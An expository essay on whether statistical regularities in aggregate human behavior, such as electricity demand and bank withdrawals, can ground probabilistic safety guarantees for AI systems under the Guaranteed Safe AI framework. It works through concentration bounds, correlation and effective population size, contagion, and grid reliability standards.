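# Population-Level Regularities of Human Behavior as a Basis for Safety Guarantees

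## What a safety guarantee about a population claims

An aggregate regularity is a stable pattern in a total or average over many people. Hourly electricity demand is the standard example. Nobody can predict when a given household will switch on its oven, but a country's total demand follows a daily curve regular enough for grid operators to schedule power stations by it. Road traffic, cash withdrawals and epidemics often show similar patterns, and engineers, bankers and health officials plan around them. These patterns can fail, sometimes badly, when many people change their behavior together.

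These regularities matter to AI safety because of a proposal that AI systems in critical roles should carry mathematical guarantees, much as regulators require rigorous certification for aircraft and nuclear plants. Many of these systems would act among people, so proving them safe requires some description of what those people will do. Nobody can describe individual behavior well enough for this, but a description of the population's aggregate behavior might be enough. Whether it is depends a good deal on what the guarantee is supposed to claim.

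### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several existing lines of research under one definition. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, detailed enough to predict what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and may set a maximum probability of violation. The verifier is a procedure that checks, with a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

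For example, an AI controller might balance an electricity grid by deciding from moment to moment which power stations and batteries to use so that supply matches demand. Its world model would describe the power stations, the lines, the weather and the customers. A specification might require that the probability of demand exceeding supply at any time in the coming year be at most one in a thousand. The verifier would then have to show that the controller keeps to that limit in the world the model describes.

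Grid operators could use such a proof. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, they keep extra fossil fuel plants ready because they lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. The article puts the UK National Grid's spending on balancing at over £3 billion a year. Keeping less backup capacity would save money if somebody could show that it was safe. According to the research project *ARIA SAGEflex*, teams of learning agents could coordinate flexible demand at the edge of the grid, but system operators do not adopt them because they come without safety guarantees.

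In the formal version of the definition, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. A world model m assigns to each state and action a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. It uses a set because the modeler may not know which distribution is right and may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the candidates. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and it is normal when modeling people. The specification is a function ψ(π, m) with values between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

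Dalrymple and colleagues rank the verifiers behind such guarantees from level 0, which yields no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a human to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. They also rank world models from 0 to 5, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. Even the highest-level verifier does not correct errors in a low-level world model. If the model describes the customers wrongly, the proof about the controller remains valid, but the power may still fail.

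### People inside the world model

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that in many cases the world model will have to include human behavior, and that it seems "dubious to presuppose" that anyone can build a model of that behavior which is both interpretable and highly accurate. Such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It also says that different parts of one system will likely reach different levels of rigor. An engineer may be able to treat the sensors at level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world, but won't be able to treat social phenomena that rigorously.

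They avoid the difficulty with a nondeterministic model, which lists the behaviors each person might show but gives them no probabilities, so it does not predict what anyone will do. Nondeterminism is a term from the theory of computation and does not mean randomness here. The verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for every combination of behaviors. The model can stay simple enough to read, and it is sound (it leaves out nothing that could really happen) as long as the sets of behaviors are wide enough.

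A model that allows for every possible behavior can produce a very wide bound. Suppose a grid serves one million homes, and the wiring of each limits it to 10 kilowatts. A model that allows every home any draw from 0 to 10 kilowatts is certainly sound, but it also allows a total of 10 gigawatts, because every home could reach its limit in the same minute. If the usual evening peak is 1.5 gigawatts, a controller needs more than six times its normal capacity to satisfy the specification. Specialists in formal methods call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but almost useless.

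To get a useful bound, the modeler has to restrict the combinations. The world model might admit only those in which the total stays between 0.8 and 2 gigawatts. This still allows any one household to behave unusually, since one household barely changes the total, but it rules out a million households doing the same unusual thing together. An aggregate regularity would serve as this kind of restriction in a safety proof, and the formal definition allows it. But the range is an empirical claim that no theorem supplies, so someone has to defend it with data.

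Nora Ammann, who contributed to the paper, defended the framework in writing within a year of its publication. She granted that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that cannot be reliably abstracted using the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages over many independent cases converge. She placed safe chatbots outside its scope because she considered natural language too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, but she included electrical grids and supply chains. She also argued that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and sufficient without specifying the actual temperature. Her example of a workable abstraction was a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers modeled the soft contact between the paddle's rubber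 and the ball with three extra springs. The robot plays well enough to beat most people, although, as she noted, the abstraction has no certified error bound.

Critics with a background in formal methods do not accept this. One of them, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can avoid being vacuous, or that anyone will specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. Another asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A third criticism concerns the word "guarantee". Structural engineers and drone makers also have failure rates, mostly from past results, but they call them estimates. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software for the lander that set the Perseverance rover down on Mars, but their proof covered only the code and not the physics of landing.

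The example of the million homes suggests that each side is partly right. If the model must be sound for each person separately, with no assumption about how people's actions are related, the critics seem right that the bound will be worthless for any large population. Restricting the total makes the bound useful, and the restriction can be stated without a theory of psychology. But the soundness of the bound is then an empirical matter, and the objection about estimates applies in full. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This helps less than it appears to, because a planner needs only one course of action that works, while a guarantee has to cover every course of events that the specification forbids.

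Trying to build such a guarantee may settle part of the disagreement. Ammann now directs a program called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) listed electricity grid balancing first among its examples of early demonstration areas. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced it in May 2026, starts with cybersecurity instead. It leaves energy and transport for later, as the tools mature, and still lists grid balancing among the applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. It also includes epidemiology, but there the aim is only to make scientific models auditable and useful for decisions, without certifying any autonomous system, and the verifier may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Ammann's stated reasons for starting with software are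 urgency and the room for progress there, not the difficulty of modeling populations, but the new order still postpones the test most relevant to population-level guarantees.

### Four claims that share a name

People use the word guarantee for at least four different claims, and a proof of one is easily taken for a proof of another.

A worst-case bound claims that the outcome is acceptable for every behavior the world model allows, without assigning probabilities to those behaviors. For household demand, this means that no combination of demand in the model's set exceeds the available supply. A wider set makes the bound stronger but harder to meet. If the set includes a million homes all drawing their maximum at once, the supply must cover the sum of those maximums.

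A probability bound is a claim that, under the model, the chance of a violation over a stated period is at most some number δ. If the model contains several distributions, the bound must hold for the least favorable one. The one-in-a-thousand specification for the grid is a bound of this kind. Bad outcomes remain possible, so a blackout in the first month would not refute the bound, although it would be good reason to doubt the model.

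Planners often use a looser standard, a long-run frequency target, such as no more than one hour of shortage a year on average. Nine years without a shortage and a tenth with a ten-hour blackout would meet that target, and so would ten years with an hour of shortage each, though the public is unlikely to regard the two histories as equivalent. A target also guarantees nothing until someone shows that the system will meet it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more informative measure, the societal risk curve, which gives a yearly frequency for adverse events of each size and would therefore distinguish the two histories.

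A conditional guarantee holds only while stated assumptions about the environment hold. In one sense every guarantee in the framework is conditional, since each is relative to a world model, but guarantees differ in whether anyone has written the assumptions down in a form that an observer could find false. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much the condition weakens a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, and the policy provably satisfies the specification over n steps in the model, then one should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is an hour and ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 99.8 percent over a day but about 42 percent over a year of 8,760 hours, even with a perfect proof. The calculation is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model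 as a possible disaster, but it explains why they suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next.

A conditional guarantee gives its holder a reason to monitor the system at run time, because they need to know whether the condition still holds. The critic who found the approximations laughable also remarked that planning such monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection is fair against anyone who promises an unconditional guarantee, but it doesn't apply to a conditional one.

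### The argument from totals

The case for building guarantees on aggregate regularities can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Individuals cannot be predicted.
2. Many safety specifications depend only on totals.
3. Totals over many people stay within known bounds with known probability.
4. The conditions for this persist in use, or their failure is noticed in time.

Therefore a guarantee is possible.

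If the premises are true, they support a probability bound that is guaranteed only while the conditions hold. They do not support a worst-case bound, because the third premise leaves some probability outside the bounds and the fourth allows the conditions to lapse. They therefore cannot establish with certainty that a million households will never act together.

Few people dispute the first premise in the relevant sense, that no model of individuals is good enough to support a proof. The second premise is true of some specifications and false of others, and one system may involve both kinds. Total demand determines whether a power grid has enough generation, but the cable to one street can overheat because of what a few dozen homes do on a single unusual evening. A requirement that no person come to harm applies to each person, so an average cannot show that it is met.

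The third premise contains the mathematics, and it includes the condition that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with two redundant machine components, each of which fails with probability at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, so that knowing whether one component has failed gives no information about the other, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². For n = 1,000, that bound is one in a million. If whatever breaks the first always breaks the second, the bound is only one in a thousand. The same condition applies to people, whose failures can also become linked because they talk to each other.

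Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give a reason to worry about the fourth premise. They note that a million miles of safe driving by an autonomous car is evidence about its failure rate, but that human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the old figure then no longer applies. The drivers' change would be a strategic response, a change of behavior made because of a rule, forecast or model that people know about. Strategic response is one form of correlated shift, a change of behavior by many people at once. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. In the grid example, the controller might do so directly, since shifting the demand of many homes alters the total on which its own guarantee rests.

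It is hard to build an alarm for the point where a regularity in human behavior fails if nobody can say precisely where that point is. Physicists can say fairly exactly where Newtonian mechanics stops working, but Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that theories of the social world have fuzzy boundaries and tend to imply that human behavior is unpredictable. Worden considers using broad probability distributions over outcomes and theories instead, and accepting that a system built on them will refuse some actions that would have been harmless. Grid operators already do something similar when they keep spare plants ready. The alarm must also leave time for something else to take over, because a grid controller, like the controller of a moving car, cannot simply switch off when its model fails.

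## Independence and correlation in large populations

Some of the best-known early evidence that totals are predictable comes from crime. In *Recherches sur le penchant au crime aux différens âges* (1831), the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet described prisons, galleys and scaffolds as a budget that society pays with frightening regularity. Four years later, using French criminal court records from 1826 to 1831, he went further and claimed that we can tell in advance how many people will become murderers, forgers and poisoners, almost as we can predict births and deaths (reprinted in the University of St Andrews' *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, 2006).

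By the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, Quetelet had twelve years of French data. He reported that the courts of assize tried between about 7,000 and 8,000 people each year, and that the largest number were always aged 21 to 25. He compared these figures with ten years of deaths in Paris and found the deaths less regular than the crimes. Marriages in Belgium were also more regular than deaths, although people choose whether to marry. Between 1825 and 1845, the gap between the highest and lowest yearly totals there was little more than half as large for marriages as for deaths.

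Quetelet attributed this regularity to stable causes. He argued that as long as a society keeps its laws, schools and religion, the yearly count will oscillate around a fixed mean, and that if those causes change, the count will change too. When critics called him a fatalist, he answered that reform could therefore reduce crime. He also insisted that his laws did not apply to individuals, just as nobody can use a mortality table to find the date of their own death.

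Constant causes explain why the mean is stable, but not why each year's count stays close to it. If the same causes affected everyone at the same time, crime could be rampant one year and absent the next and still have a steady long-run average. For yearly counts to stay close to the mean, people must also act independently of one another. *Statistical Regularity and Free Will* (Seneta, 2003) reports that the Russian mathematician P.A. Nekrasov, who revised Quetelet's theory in 1902, considered this independence the prime cause of statistical regularity.

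Quetelet's own figures are a reason for caution. If about 7,500 people a year came before the courts independently of each other, the standard deviation of the yearly count would be roughly the square root of 7,500, or 87, and nearly every year would fall between 7,250 and 7,750. The range he reported is about twice as wide. He gave only round numbers, and gradual changes in law or policing may account for the difference. Still, a count can evidently look steady to an official and vary more than independence allows.

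### The law of large numbers and Hoeffding's inequality

The law of large numbers applies to independent quantities X₁, …, Xₙ with the same distribution and mean μ. For every margin t > 0, the probability that their average X̄ₙ differs from μ by t or more goes to zero as n grows. *A Biased Review of Sociophysics* (Stauffer, 2012) gives insurance as the classic application. Nobody knows which ship will sink or which customer will die this year, but an insurer with enough customers can predict its total payments.

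The law does not say how large n has to be, and a safety guarantee needs a number. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding supplies one. If each X lies between 0 and 1, then

P(X̄ₙ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. It requires no knowledge of the distribution beyond its range. The number of people appears in the exponent, so doubling the population squares the bound.

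Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors with equal balances. Each has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing everything today, and the bank fails if at least 500 of them (5 percent) withdraw. On average, 100 do. Xᵢ is 1 if depositor i withdraws and 0 otherwise, so μ is 0.01, the bank fails if the average reaches 0.05, and the margin t is 0.04. The exponent is 2 × 10,000 × 0.04² = 32. If the depositors act independently, the probability of failure today is therefore at most exp(−32), about 1 in 10^14. A bank that faced this risk every day would survive for more than 200 billion years on average.

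Even this bound is crude, because Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account how rarely each person withdraws. A sharper calculation that uses the 1 percent figure puts the risk below 1 in 10^179. No bank is that safe, and the figure is so low only because the calculation assumes that depositors act independently. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they withdraw together today, the bank's real risk is about one in a million.

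### The same depositors without independence

If each depositor still has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing on a given day, but we assume nothing about how their decisions are related, the simplest bound on the probability of failure is the sum of the individual probabilities. That sum is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. We can get a better bound from the average number of withdrawals, which is 100 a day. If 500 or more people withdrew on more than 20 percent of days, the average would exceed 0.2 × 500 = 100, so the probability of failure is at most 20 percent.

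No better bound is possible, because one arrangement reaches it exactly. Each day, with probability 0.2, a randomly chosen group of 500 depositors withdraws, and otherwise nobody does. Each depositor then withdraws with probability 0.2 × 500/10,000, which is again 1 percent, and the bank fails on one day in five.

*Universal concentration for sums under arbitrary dependence* (Louart and Tan, 2026) extends this reasoning from yes-or-no decisions to any quantity with a finite mean. It uses expected shortfall, a measure from finance that averages a quantity over the worst fraction p of its outcomes. The expected shortfall of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the individual shortfalls, because the worst case is that everyone's worst days coincide. The level that a quantity exceeds with probability p is never higher than its expected shortfall at p. Together, these facts bound the average under any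 dependence. For a depositor who withdraws on 1 percent of days, the average over her worst 20 percent of days is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, which is the failure threshold, so the bound is again 20 percent.

The bound does not depend on n, the number of depositors. It would still be 20 percent with a hundred million depositors, so without some assumption about dependence, a large population is no safer than a small one.

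Financial mathematicians already knew the inequality, and Louart and Tan's main contribution is to prove that it cannot be improved in the limit of large n. They use a hidden coin that lands heads with probability p. On heads, every person draws independently from the worst fraction p of their own outcomes, and on tails from the rest. For the depositors, with p = 0.2, each withdraws with probability 5 percent on heads and nobody does on tails. The number of withdrawals on a heads day clusters around 500 and reaches it only about half the time, but the overall probability of crossing any threshold slightly below 5 percent tends to 20 percent as the population grows. Louart and Tan leave open whether the bound can be reached exactly for finite n in general, but it can be in this example if exactly 500 depositors withdraw on heads.

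For some quantities the general bound is more useful. Suppose each home has a probability of at most exp(−x) of drawing more than x kilowatts. Louart and Tan's result implies that the average over all homes exceeds x with probability at most e·exp(−x), where e is about 2.7, however the homes' loads depend on each other. The probability of an average above 7 kilowatts is then at most 0.25 percent. But for an average above 2 kilowatts the bound is 37 percent, and a planner who wants to save on backup capacity cares about levels not far above the normal load.

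The bank cannot tell from individual records which of the two worlds it is in, because even over decades any one customer would make withdrawals on 1 percent of days in both. Daily totals would quickly distinguish these two worlds, since in the second there are no withdrawals on four days out of five. Other forms of dependence are harder to detect. Suppose that on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, all the depositors withdraw, and that on every other day they act independently, each with a 0.99 percent chance of withdrawing. Each person's overall rate is still 1 percent. Ten years of daily totals have about a 70 percent chance of containing no mass withdrawal, and in that case they would fit independence very well. The daily risk of failure would still be 1 in 10,000, about eight billion times the Hoeffding bound.

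### The effective number of people

For cases between full independence and the worst case, the usual measure of dependence is the correlation ρ, which describes how closely two people's actions vary together. It is 0 if their actions have no linear association and 1 if they move identically.

Let each person's action have variance s², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρs². To get the variance of the average, divide by n²:

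Var(X̄ₙ) = [ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²]/n² = (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When ρ = 0, the variance of the average is s²/n, the same as for independent people, and it shrinks to zero as the population grows. With any fixed positive ρ, it falls only to ρs², so beyond a certain size, adding people hardly makes the average steadier.

Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent people whose average would vary just as much. This is the effective number:

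n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

However large n becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01 a million people count as about 100.

| Population | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

The table also shows why a small trial can mislead. In a group of 100 people, a correlation of 0.001 lowers the effective number by less than a tenth and would be almost impossible to detect. In a city of a million, the same correlation lowers it by 99.9 percent. At ρ = 1 the whole population counts as one person. Stauffer describes something close to this when he writes that the law of large numbers no longer holds once debts couple all the banks and governments together.

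In the world where exactly 500 depositors sometimes withdraw together, the correlation between any two of the 10,000 depositors is only about 0.04, which most researchers would call negligible. But it reduces their effective number to about 25, and the probability of failure in that world is 20 percent.

The effective number describes only the variance, so it cannot simply replace n in Hoeffding's inequality. Two versions of the bank, both with ρ very close to 0.01, have very different chances of failure. In the first, exactly 500 depositors withdraw on one day in 17 and exactly 75 on every other day, which again averages 100. This bank fails with probability 5.9 percent, the highest probability that a correlation of 0.01 permits. The second is the bank whose depositors all withdraw on one day in 10,000. Its failure probability is about 600 times smaller, although every depositor withdraws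 when it fails. The two banks differ in tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together, which an ordinary correlation figure may not show. Tail dependence mattered a great deal for the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to price pools of loans before 2008.

### Concentration around a random level

A modeler who cannot assume that people act independently may still be willing to assume that they are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of behavior stays the same when people swap places. For the depositors, the probability of a given pattern of withdrawals would then depend on how many people withdraw, not on which ones.

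By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever is a mixture of independent sequences. It is as if a probability distribution were first drawn for the day and each person then acted independently according to it. The depositors might have a withdrawal rate of 0.5 percent on a quiet day and 3 percent on a nervous one. Their withdrawals are independent given the rate, but correlated for someone who does not know it, because each withdrawal is evidence that today's rate is high.

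Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, work out what remains of Hoeffding's inequality in this setting. The average still concentrates, and at the same exponential rate, but around the random level that chance drew in the first stage and not around the overall mean. If L is that level, then

P(|X̄ₙ − L| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The proof applies the classical inequality to each distribution that could be drawn, then averages the results over the draw. In one example, the level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. In each of ten simulated runs, the average settles down as observations accumulate, but different runs settle at different values. Someone who watched only one run would see the law of large numbers hold and could easily mistake that run's level for a constant.

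They also give an extreme case that shows why data on individuals cannot identify the level of correlation. If everyone copies the result of one fair coin, each person acts with probability one half, just as they would if everyone tossed their own. But the fraction of people who act is always 0 or 1 when they share a coin, while it approaches one half as the population grows when they toss separately.

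This splits the uncertainty about a large population into the scatter of individuals around the day's level, which a large enough population makes arbitrarily small, and uncertainty about the level itself, which population size does not affect. For exchangeable depositors, ρ is the variance of the level divided by s², so a correlation of 0.01 means that the daily rate varies by about one percentage point, which is as large as its mean of 1 percent.

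A guarantee is still possible if the level has a known maximum. Gottschling and Caprio prove that the average exceeds this maximum by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). If the withdrawal rate never rises above 3 percent, then t is 0.02 and the bank's risk is at most exp(−8), about 1 in 3,000. With a million depositors, the risk would be negligible. But Gottschling and Caprio stress that the maximum is generally unknown and does not follow from individual behavior, so the theorem alone does not give a usable confidence interval.

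The ceiling has to come from data on many days or from knowledge of the causes. One day's withdrawals by 10,000 people show that day's level fairly precisely, but they count as only one observation for estimating how the level varies. Ten years without a failure provide at most 3,650 observations. Even if the days are independent and nothing about the bank has changed, that record shows only that the daily failure probability is below about 1 in 1,200, at 95 percent confidence. This bound is far above 1 in 10^14, and having ten times as many depositors would not lower it.

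The theorem also applies only to sequences that could continue forever, and Gottschling and Caprio leave finite populations to future work. It assumes that people are exchangeable, but a firm that keeps its payroll in the bank does not behave like a pensioner, and two members of one family resemble each other more than two strangers do. A modeler can divide people into groups and assume exchangeability within each, but then needs a ceiling for every group and some account of how the groups' behavior is correlated.

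### A test on 228 populations

Demographers can test the variance formula against population growth rates. If births, deaths and migrations were independent, the standard deviation of a population's yearly growth rate would fall as N^(−1/2), where N is the population's size, so a population 100 times larger would have a standard deviation one-tenth as large. If every pair of people had the same positive correlation, the standard deviation would level off in large populations.

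Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, tested this on 228 indigenous populations in Brazil. They collected about 1,580 census estimates made between 1749 and 2023, with a median of about 414 people, and calculated 1,353 growth rates from successive counts. They then sorted these rates into 13 classes of population size, each twice as large as the one before, and measured the spread within each class. The spread fell with population size N as N^(−0.26) (confidence interval for the exponent: −0.30 to −0.21). At this rate, making a population 100 times larger reduces the spread of its growth rates only to about a third.

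In the variance formula, an exponent near −1/4 requires a correlation that weakens in proportion to N^(−1/2) as the population grows, rather than one that is zero or constant. The effective number then grows like the square root of N. Hamilton and Walker conclude that a community of 400 behaves like about 20 independent units. They attribute this to kinship, shared food and land, and epidemics that strike many households at once. They also find it paradoxical that people cooperate to protect each other from bad luck, yet this sharing makes the whole group less steady.

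The finding is good evidence against simple independence, but it is weaker evidence for this explanation. Hamilton and Walker inferred the correlation between individuals from the spread of growth rates and did not measure it directly. Other things could also slow the decline in volatility. Census takers may misjudge large populations by as large a percentage as small ones, which would add a spread that does not shrink with size. Each class also mixes different peoples and periods, so lasting differences between them count as volatility. The individual series are short, sparse and uneven, and the exponent comes from a line fitted to 13 points. The exponent describes only how the effective number of units grows with population size, so the figure of 20 units for 400 people needs a further assumption. Hamilton and Walker hypothesize that the rule may apply to human populations in general, but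 data from small communities with a history of devastating epidemics are a poor basis for estimating the correlation in a modern city.

### Common shock, contagion and coordination

A guarantee may depend on why people move together, which a correlation figure does not show. Correlated shifts have three main causes. In a common shock, an outside event affects everyone, as when a storm cuts off card payments and all of a bank's depositors need cash. In contagion, people act because they see others act, as when depositors join a queue because it is growing. In coordination, people agree, openly or tacitly, to act together, as when depositors arrange in a group chat to withdraw on Friday. Bank runs can combine all three.

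A common shock is the easiest source of correlation to handle, because the random level in de Finetti's theorem then has an observable cause. Households' heater use is strongly correlated over a whole winter because they all respond to cold spells, but at a given temperature it may be close to independent. A modeler can include temperature in the world model, prove a bound for each temperature, and make the guarantee conditional on the temperature staying within a given range. The bound then depends on the weather record being long enough and on the modeler having found all the important shocks.

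Telling a shock from contagion is difficult even with detailed data. In *Surges of Collective Human Activity Emerge From Simple Pairwise Correlations*, Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) recorded which of 100 scientists at a European research institution sent an email in each two-minute window over 526 days. Most pairs of scientists were only weakly correlated, yet six or more people were active in about 1,500 windows, nearly three a day. When Lynn and colleagues shuffled the timing of each person's emails to remove the correlations, no such window occurred. Under independence, any given pattern with seven active people should have appeared about once in 10^20 seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe.

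They then compared two explanations for the correlation. One model let each person's activity vary with the time of the week, as it would under a shared work schedule, but otherwise treated people as independent. The other left out the time of the week and used only each person's average activity and the correlation between each pair of people. In groups of ten people, the schedule model captured about 67 percent of the total correlation and the pairwise model about 89 percent. For private messages, the figures were 5 and 87 percent. The links in the fitted pairwise model also resembled the network of who wrote to whom, which suggests that people were responding to each other.

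These percentages do not measure the share of surges that contagion caused, because the pairwise model captures correlations from a shared schedule along with any real influence. The two figures therefore overlap. An announcement sent to the whole institution would produce similar correlations. Lynn and colleagues establish more firmly that correlations too weak to notice in any one pair can together produce surges that would be almost impossible under an independent model.

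Contagion can also make a total very sensitive to small changes in the makeup of the population. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained this in 1978 with a model of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he joins. Suppose a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one participant, because nobody else would be willing to join a single rioter. A survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds, whose average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51.

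The perfect ladder of thresholds is contrived, and in most large crowds one person would make no such difference, but a similar jump can occur with smoother distributions. Let F(r) be the share of people who will act once a share r is already acting. Participation starts with the people who act unprompted and grows until F(r) = r, when nobody else wants to join. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 percent of the population and a standard deviation of 12 points, participation stops at about 4 percent. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 13 points, practically everyone joins. The share who act unprompted differs by less than one percentage point between the two populations.

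Years of observations from the first population would show a small, steady total, which would not indicate how near the population was to the jump. To give a guarantee, an engineer would have to know the distribution of thresholds, though people may not know their own, or watch the early stages closely enough to intervene. The threshold model assumes that everyone sees the whole crowd and that thresholds stay fixed, so it is better evidence that such jumps are possible than of how often they happen.

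Coordination undermines a different part of the statistical argument. A storm or a rumor is unlikely to lead exactly 500 depositors to withdraw, just enough to break the bank. But a group that wants to break the bank can aim for that number if its members know the threshold, and it can choose the day. If the group chose the day because the bank had published its reserves, its action would also be a strategic response. The frequency of past failures is little help in predicting what such a group will do, especially if it formed last week. A cap on total daily withdrawals would protect the bank's cash however many people had agreed to come, but that protection would come from a rule the bank enforces, not from regularities in depositors' behavior.

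## Electricity demand and reliability standards

Electricity supply is probably the closest thing to a working probabilistic guarantee about human behavior. Planners in North America set a limit on how often demand may exceed supply, estimate that frequency by simulating the system many thousands of times, and call for more capacity if the estimate exceeds the limit. The limit is the safety specification and the simulation is the verifier. Customers decide for themselves when to cook or shower, so the procedure works only if their total demand is regular.

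### Why household peaks do not coincide

The diversity factor of a group of customers is the sum of their individual maximum demands divided by the maximum demand of the group. If every home reached its maximum at the same time, the factor would be 1. In practice it is well above 1, because one family is showering while another is cooking and a third is out.

Suppose an electric shower draws 8 kilowatts, and each home has a 5 percent chance of running one at any moment in the evening, independently of other homes. The table shows the supply needed to meet shower demand 99.9 percent of the time.

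| Homes | Showers running on average | Supply needed | Supply per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8 kW | 8 kW |
| 50 | 2.5 | 64 kW | 1.28 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 405 MW | 0.41 kW |

If we treat the supply needed as the group's maximum, the diversity factor is about 6 for a street of 50 homes and nearly 20 for the city. Most of the saving comes from the first few dozen homes. After that, the supply needed per home approaches 0.4 kilowatts, which is 5 percent of 8 kilowatts, and adding more homes cannot bring it below that.

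The 5 percent also varies. It is far lower at three in the morning, and similar figures for heaters rise in a cold spell. Like the depositors' daily withdrawal rate, these figures change for everyone at once, so diversity does not steady them. Diversity can also disappear when people have a reason to act at the same time. If a million electric car owners set their cars to start charging at midnight, when a cheap night rate begins, the diversity factor of the chargers falls close to 1.

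### Forecasting tomorrow's demand

Since averaging takes care of individual scatter, forecasters can concentrate on the overall level of demand. A simple day-ahead model has the form

D = b(hour, day) + w(weather) + r + e,

where D is demand in a given hour. The baseline b depends on the hour and on whether the day is a working day, a weekend or a holiday. The weather term w is roughly V-shaped in temperature, because people use more electricity for heating when it is cold and for cooling when it is hot. The correction r reflects how far demand in the last few hours or days has departed from the model, and e is the remaining error. Modern forecasts use machine learning and let these effects interact, but they rely on much the same inputs.

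On ordinary days, day-ahead forecasts for large systems are typically wrong by about 1 to 3 percent. Operators can cover errors of this size with reserves, but the errors are much larger than they would be if customers used electricity independently. In the shower example, 25 million homes would produce random scatter of less than 0.1 percent of the total. Nearly all of the forecast error must therefore come from things that customers share, such as a cold front that arrives three hours early. In the previous section's terms, the effective number of independent people on a national grid is tiny compared with the population.

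### Television surges in Britain

A correlated shift in demand need not be dangerous if forecasters can predict it. British grid controllers have long dealt with TV pickup, the surge in demand when a popular program reaches a break or ends and many viewers put the kettle on at once. The largest on record followed the World Cup semi-final of July 1990, when England lost to West Germany on penalties and demand rose by about 2,800 megawatts, equivalent to more than a million kettles at 2.5 kilowatts each.

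For those few minutes the viewers' behavior was very far from independent, but there was no blackout. Forecasters knew the television schedule and could compare earlier matches. They could not predict when a penalty shoot-out would end, but controllers could watch it on television. Controllers also had hydroelectric plants that respond very quickly. Dinorwig, a pumped-storage station in Wales, can go from standby to more than 1,000 megawatts in under a minute. The size of the surge is also limited, because a household seldom boils more than one kettle.

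Streaming has made such surges smaller, because fewer people now watch the same thing at the same time. This makes the controllers' work easier, but it also shows that a regularity they relied on depended partly on how broadcasting worked.

### One day in ten years

Day-ahead forecasts help operators decide which plants to run tomorrow. Whether there will be enough plants at all is a question for planners, who have to answer it years in advance. Their usual measure is the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of days per year on which available capacity falls short of demand:

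LOLE = Σ P(available capacity on day d < demand on day d),

where the sum runs over the days of the year. The customary North American standard is one day in ten years, or an LOLE of 0.1. Some planners have instead read the standard as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, which is a good deal looser, because most shortages last only a few hours.

To estimate the LOLE, planners start with a few decades of past weather. For each year, they use a demand model to estimate how much electricity today's customers would have used each hour in that weather. They also estimate how much wind and solar plants would have produced. They then simulate random breakdowns at every other plant, based on its failure rate, and compare available capacity with demand. They repeat this many times for each weather year and average the number of days per year with a shortage. If the average exceeds 0.1, they add capacity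 and run the simulation again. They usually express the final result as a reserve margin, the percentage by which total capacity exceeds the expected peak demand in a normal year.

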